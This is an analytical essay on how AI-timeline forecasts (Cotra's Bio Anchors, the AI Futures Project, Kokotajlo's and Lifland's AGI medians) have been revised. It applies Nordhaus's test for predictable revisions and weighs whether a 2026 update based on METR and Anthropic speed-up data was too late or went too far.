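In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated when developers could afford as much training compute as human-level AI might need, using the human brain as a guide. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits the forecast with foreseeing that computing power would drive progress, but the forecast's central date, in the 2050s, now looks far too late. By 2022 Cotra had moved to 2040. Tom Davidson later built a related model that allowed for AI speeding up research, and it initially predicted 2040. The AI Futures Project notes that updating only the model's inputs,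 to match the actual growth in compute and algorithms, moves its prediction about ten years earlier, to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Changing the question can move a date even further. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of all occupations. An aggregate of forecasts from two public sites, Metaculus and Manifold, gave a 50% chance of AGI (roughly, AI that can do almost everything people can) by 2030. At the end of 2025 this was close to Kokotajlo's median but far from the researchers'. Unless the definitions are matched, nobody can say how much of that gap is real disagreement.

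A forecast can also seem to have changed more than it did when people compare different summaries of it. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) criticizes several newspapers for comparing the project's old *most likely* year with its new *median* date. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was already 2028 when the 2027 scenario came out, so the comparison exaggerated the delay by about a year.

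Even the group's own series has this kind of inconsistency. In August 2026 the group clarified that its dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Any author who had previously allowed for government intervention would now give an earlier date, even without learning anything new about AI.

### Can we judge revisions before the outcome?

In 1987 the economist William Nordhaus described a test that works while the outcome is still unknown. If a forecast $F_t$ of some fixed quantity already uses everything the forecaster knows, only news can change it, and nobody can predict which way news will point. So each revision, $r_t = F_t - F_{t-1}$, should be unrelated to the one before it. In the regression

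$$r_t = a + b\,r_{t-1} + \text{error}$$

both $a$ and $b$ should be zero. A positive $b$ means that revisions tend to continue in the same direction, so the forecaster under-reacts and takes several steps to absorb one piece of news. A negative $b$ means that revisions tend to reverse, which is a sign of over-reaction.

Exponential smoothing can do both. If a series varies independently around a constant level, the forecast responds a little to noise and then comes back, so the correlation between successive revisions is $-\alpha/2$, or −0.1 when $\alpha$ is 0.2. After a level shift, the forecast catches up in shrinking steps, so its revisions tend to go in the same direction. A record that mixes calm periods with breaks could therefore give a $b$ near zero even though the rule reacts wrongly in both.

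Kokotajlo came close to announcing a predictable revision. On 30 December 2025 he kept his median unchanged but wrote that he had private information pointing to somewhat earlier dates and expected his next update to go that way. It did, by about a year and a half. A forecaster can expect to move in one direction without breaking the rule, provided that the less likely move would be larger. For example, if a 50% probability has an 80% chance of rising to 55%, it must have a 20% chance of falling to 30%. But Kokotajlo said the information pointed to earlier dates "in expectation", so he should probably have moved at least part of the way in December.

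The longer records also show runs. Lifland's medians for AGI, with the reasons he gives, are:

| Date of forecast | Median for AGI | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | |
| July 2022 | 2050 | Unexpectedly good results on two benchmarks |
| January 2024 | 2038 | Probably faster progress than expected, such as GPT-4 |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | Partly, time spent with people who expected AGI sooner |
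| December 2024 | 2032 | Early results of a model, and high RE-Bench scores |
| April 2025 | 2031 | Results of two versions of that model |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and evidence that AI slowed programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2035 | Early results of the new model |
| April 2026 | About mid-2033 | METR's new data and task suite |

In five of the seven pairs of successive revisions, both revisions go in the same direction. Kokotajlo's median moved from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 in December 2022, then later in steps to December 2030 by January 2026, and earlier again in April. His revisions also match in five of seven pairs, if "around 2030" in November 2025 counts as no change from the end of 2029. The August and November 2026 revisions concern other milestones, but both were towards earlier dates, and including them brings each count to seven out of nine.

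Coin tosses would produce at least seven matches out of nine about 9% of the time. The two records aren't independent, because the two men work together and share a model. With nine pairs, the standard error of $b$ is about a third, so only very strong under-reaction would be detectable. Detecting a $b$ of 0.2 would take about 100 revisions, or 25 years of quarterly updates.

Another problem is that the rule holds exactly for an average or for the probability of a fixed event, but a median date can drift even when the forecaster has made no mistake. Someone who always gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in the next year has a median 6.6 years away. Each year without AGI moves that date a year later, although the forecaster has learned nothing surprising. The test would work better on probabilities, such as the chance that top-expert-dominating AI arrives before 2028, which the six authors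 put at 35% to 65% in November.

The reasons in Lifland's table matter more than the arithmetic. In 2025, Lifland moved to later dates mostly because of work on the model, so those revisions are weak evidence of how Lifland reacts to data. If the test detected a run among them, the remedy would be to check models more thoroughly before relying on them, rather than to respond faster to benchmark scores.

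### Too late in September or too far in November?

The blogger thezvi argues that forecasters who revised sharply in November should have moved months earlier. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had reported an acceleration of at least 1.5 about six weeks before METR's report, yet many people, including METR's own team, were surprised. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. If the November revision was partly a response to September's information, it was predictable, and Nordhaus's test is meant to detect predictable revisions.

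However, Anthropic's figure was self-reported, while METR's came from outsiders with access to internal data. A forecaster who gave Anthropic's figure half weight in September and full weight after METR confirmed it would not have under-reacted.

Others worry instead that the November forecasts went too far. In thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, the same blogger agrees with the direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and fears that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. Naam goes further and says data from inside OpenAI and Google contradict the group's recent updates, among other forecasts. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that most people who worry about extreme risks still expect them in a few years rather than a few months. It also quotes a sceptic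 who complains that METR's public report "is missing too much".

Outsiders can't yet tell which side is right. The six authors relied heavily on a single assessment of one company, much of it redacted. Their forecast also assumes no further round of pauses. If there is one and 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, we won't know whether the November revision was an over-reaction.
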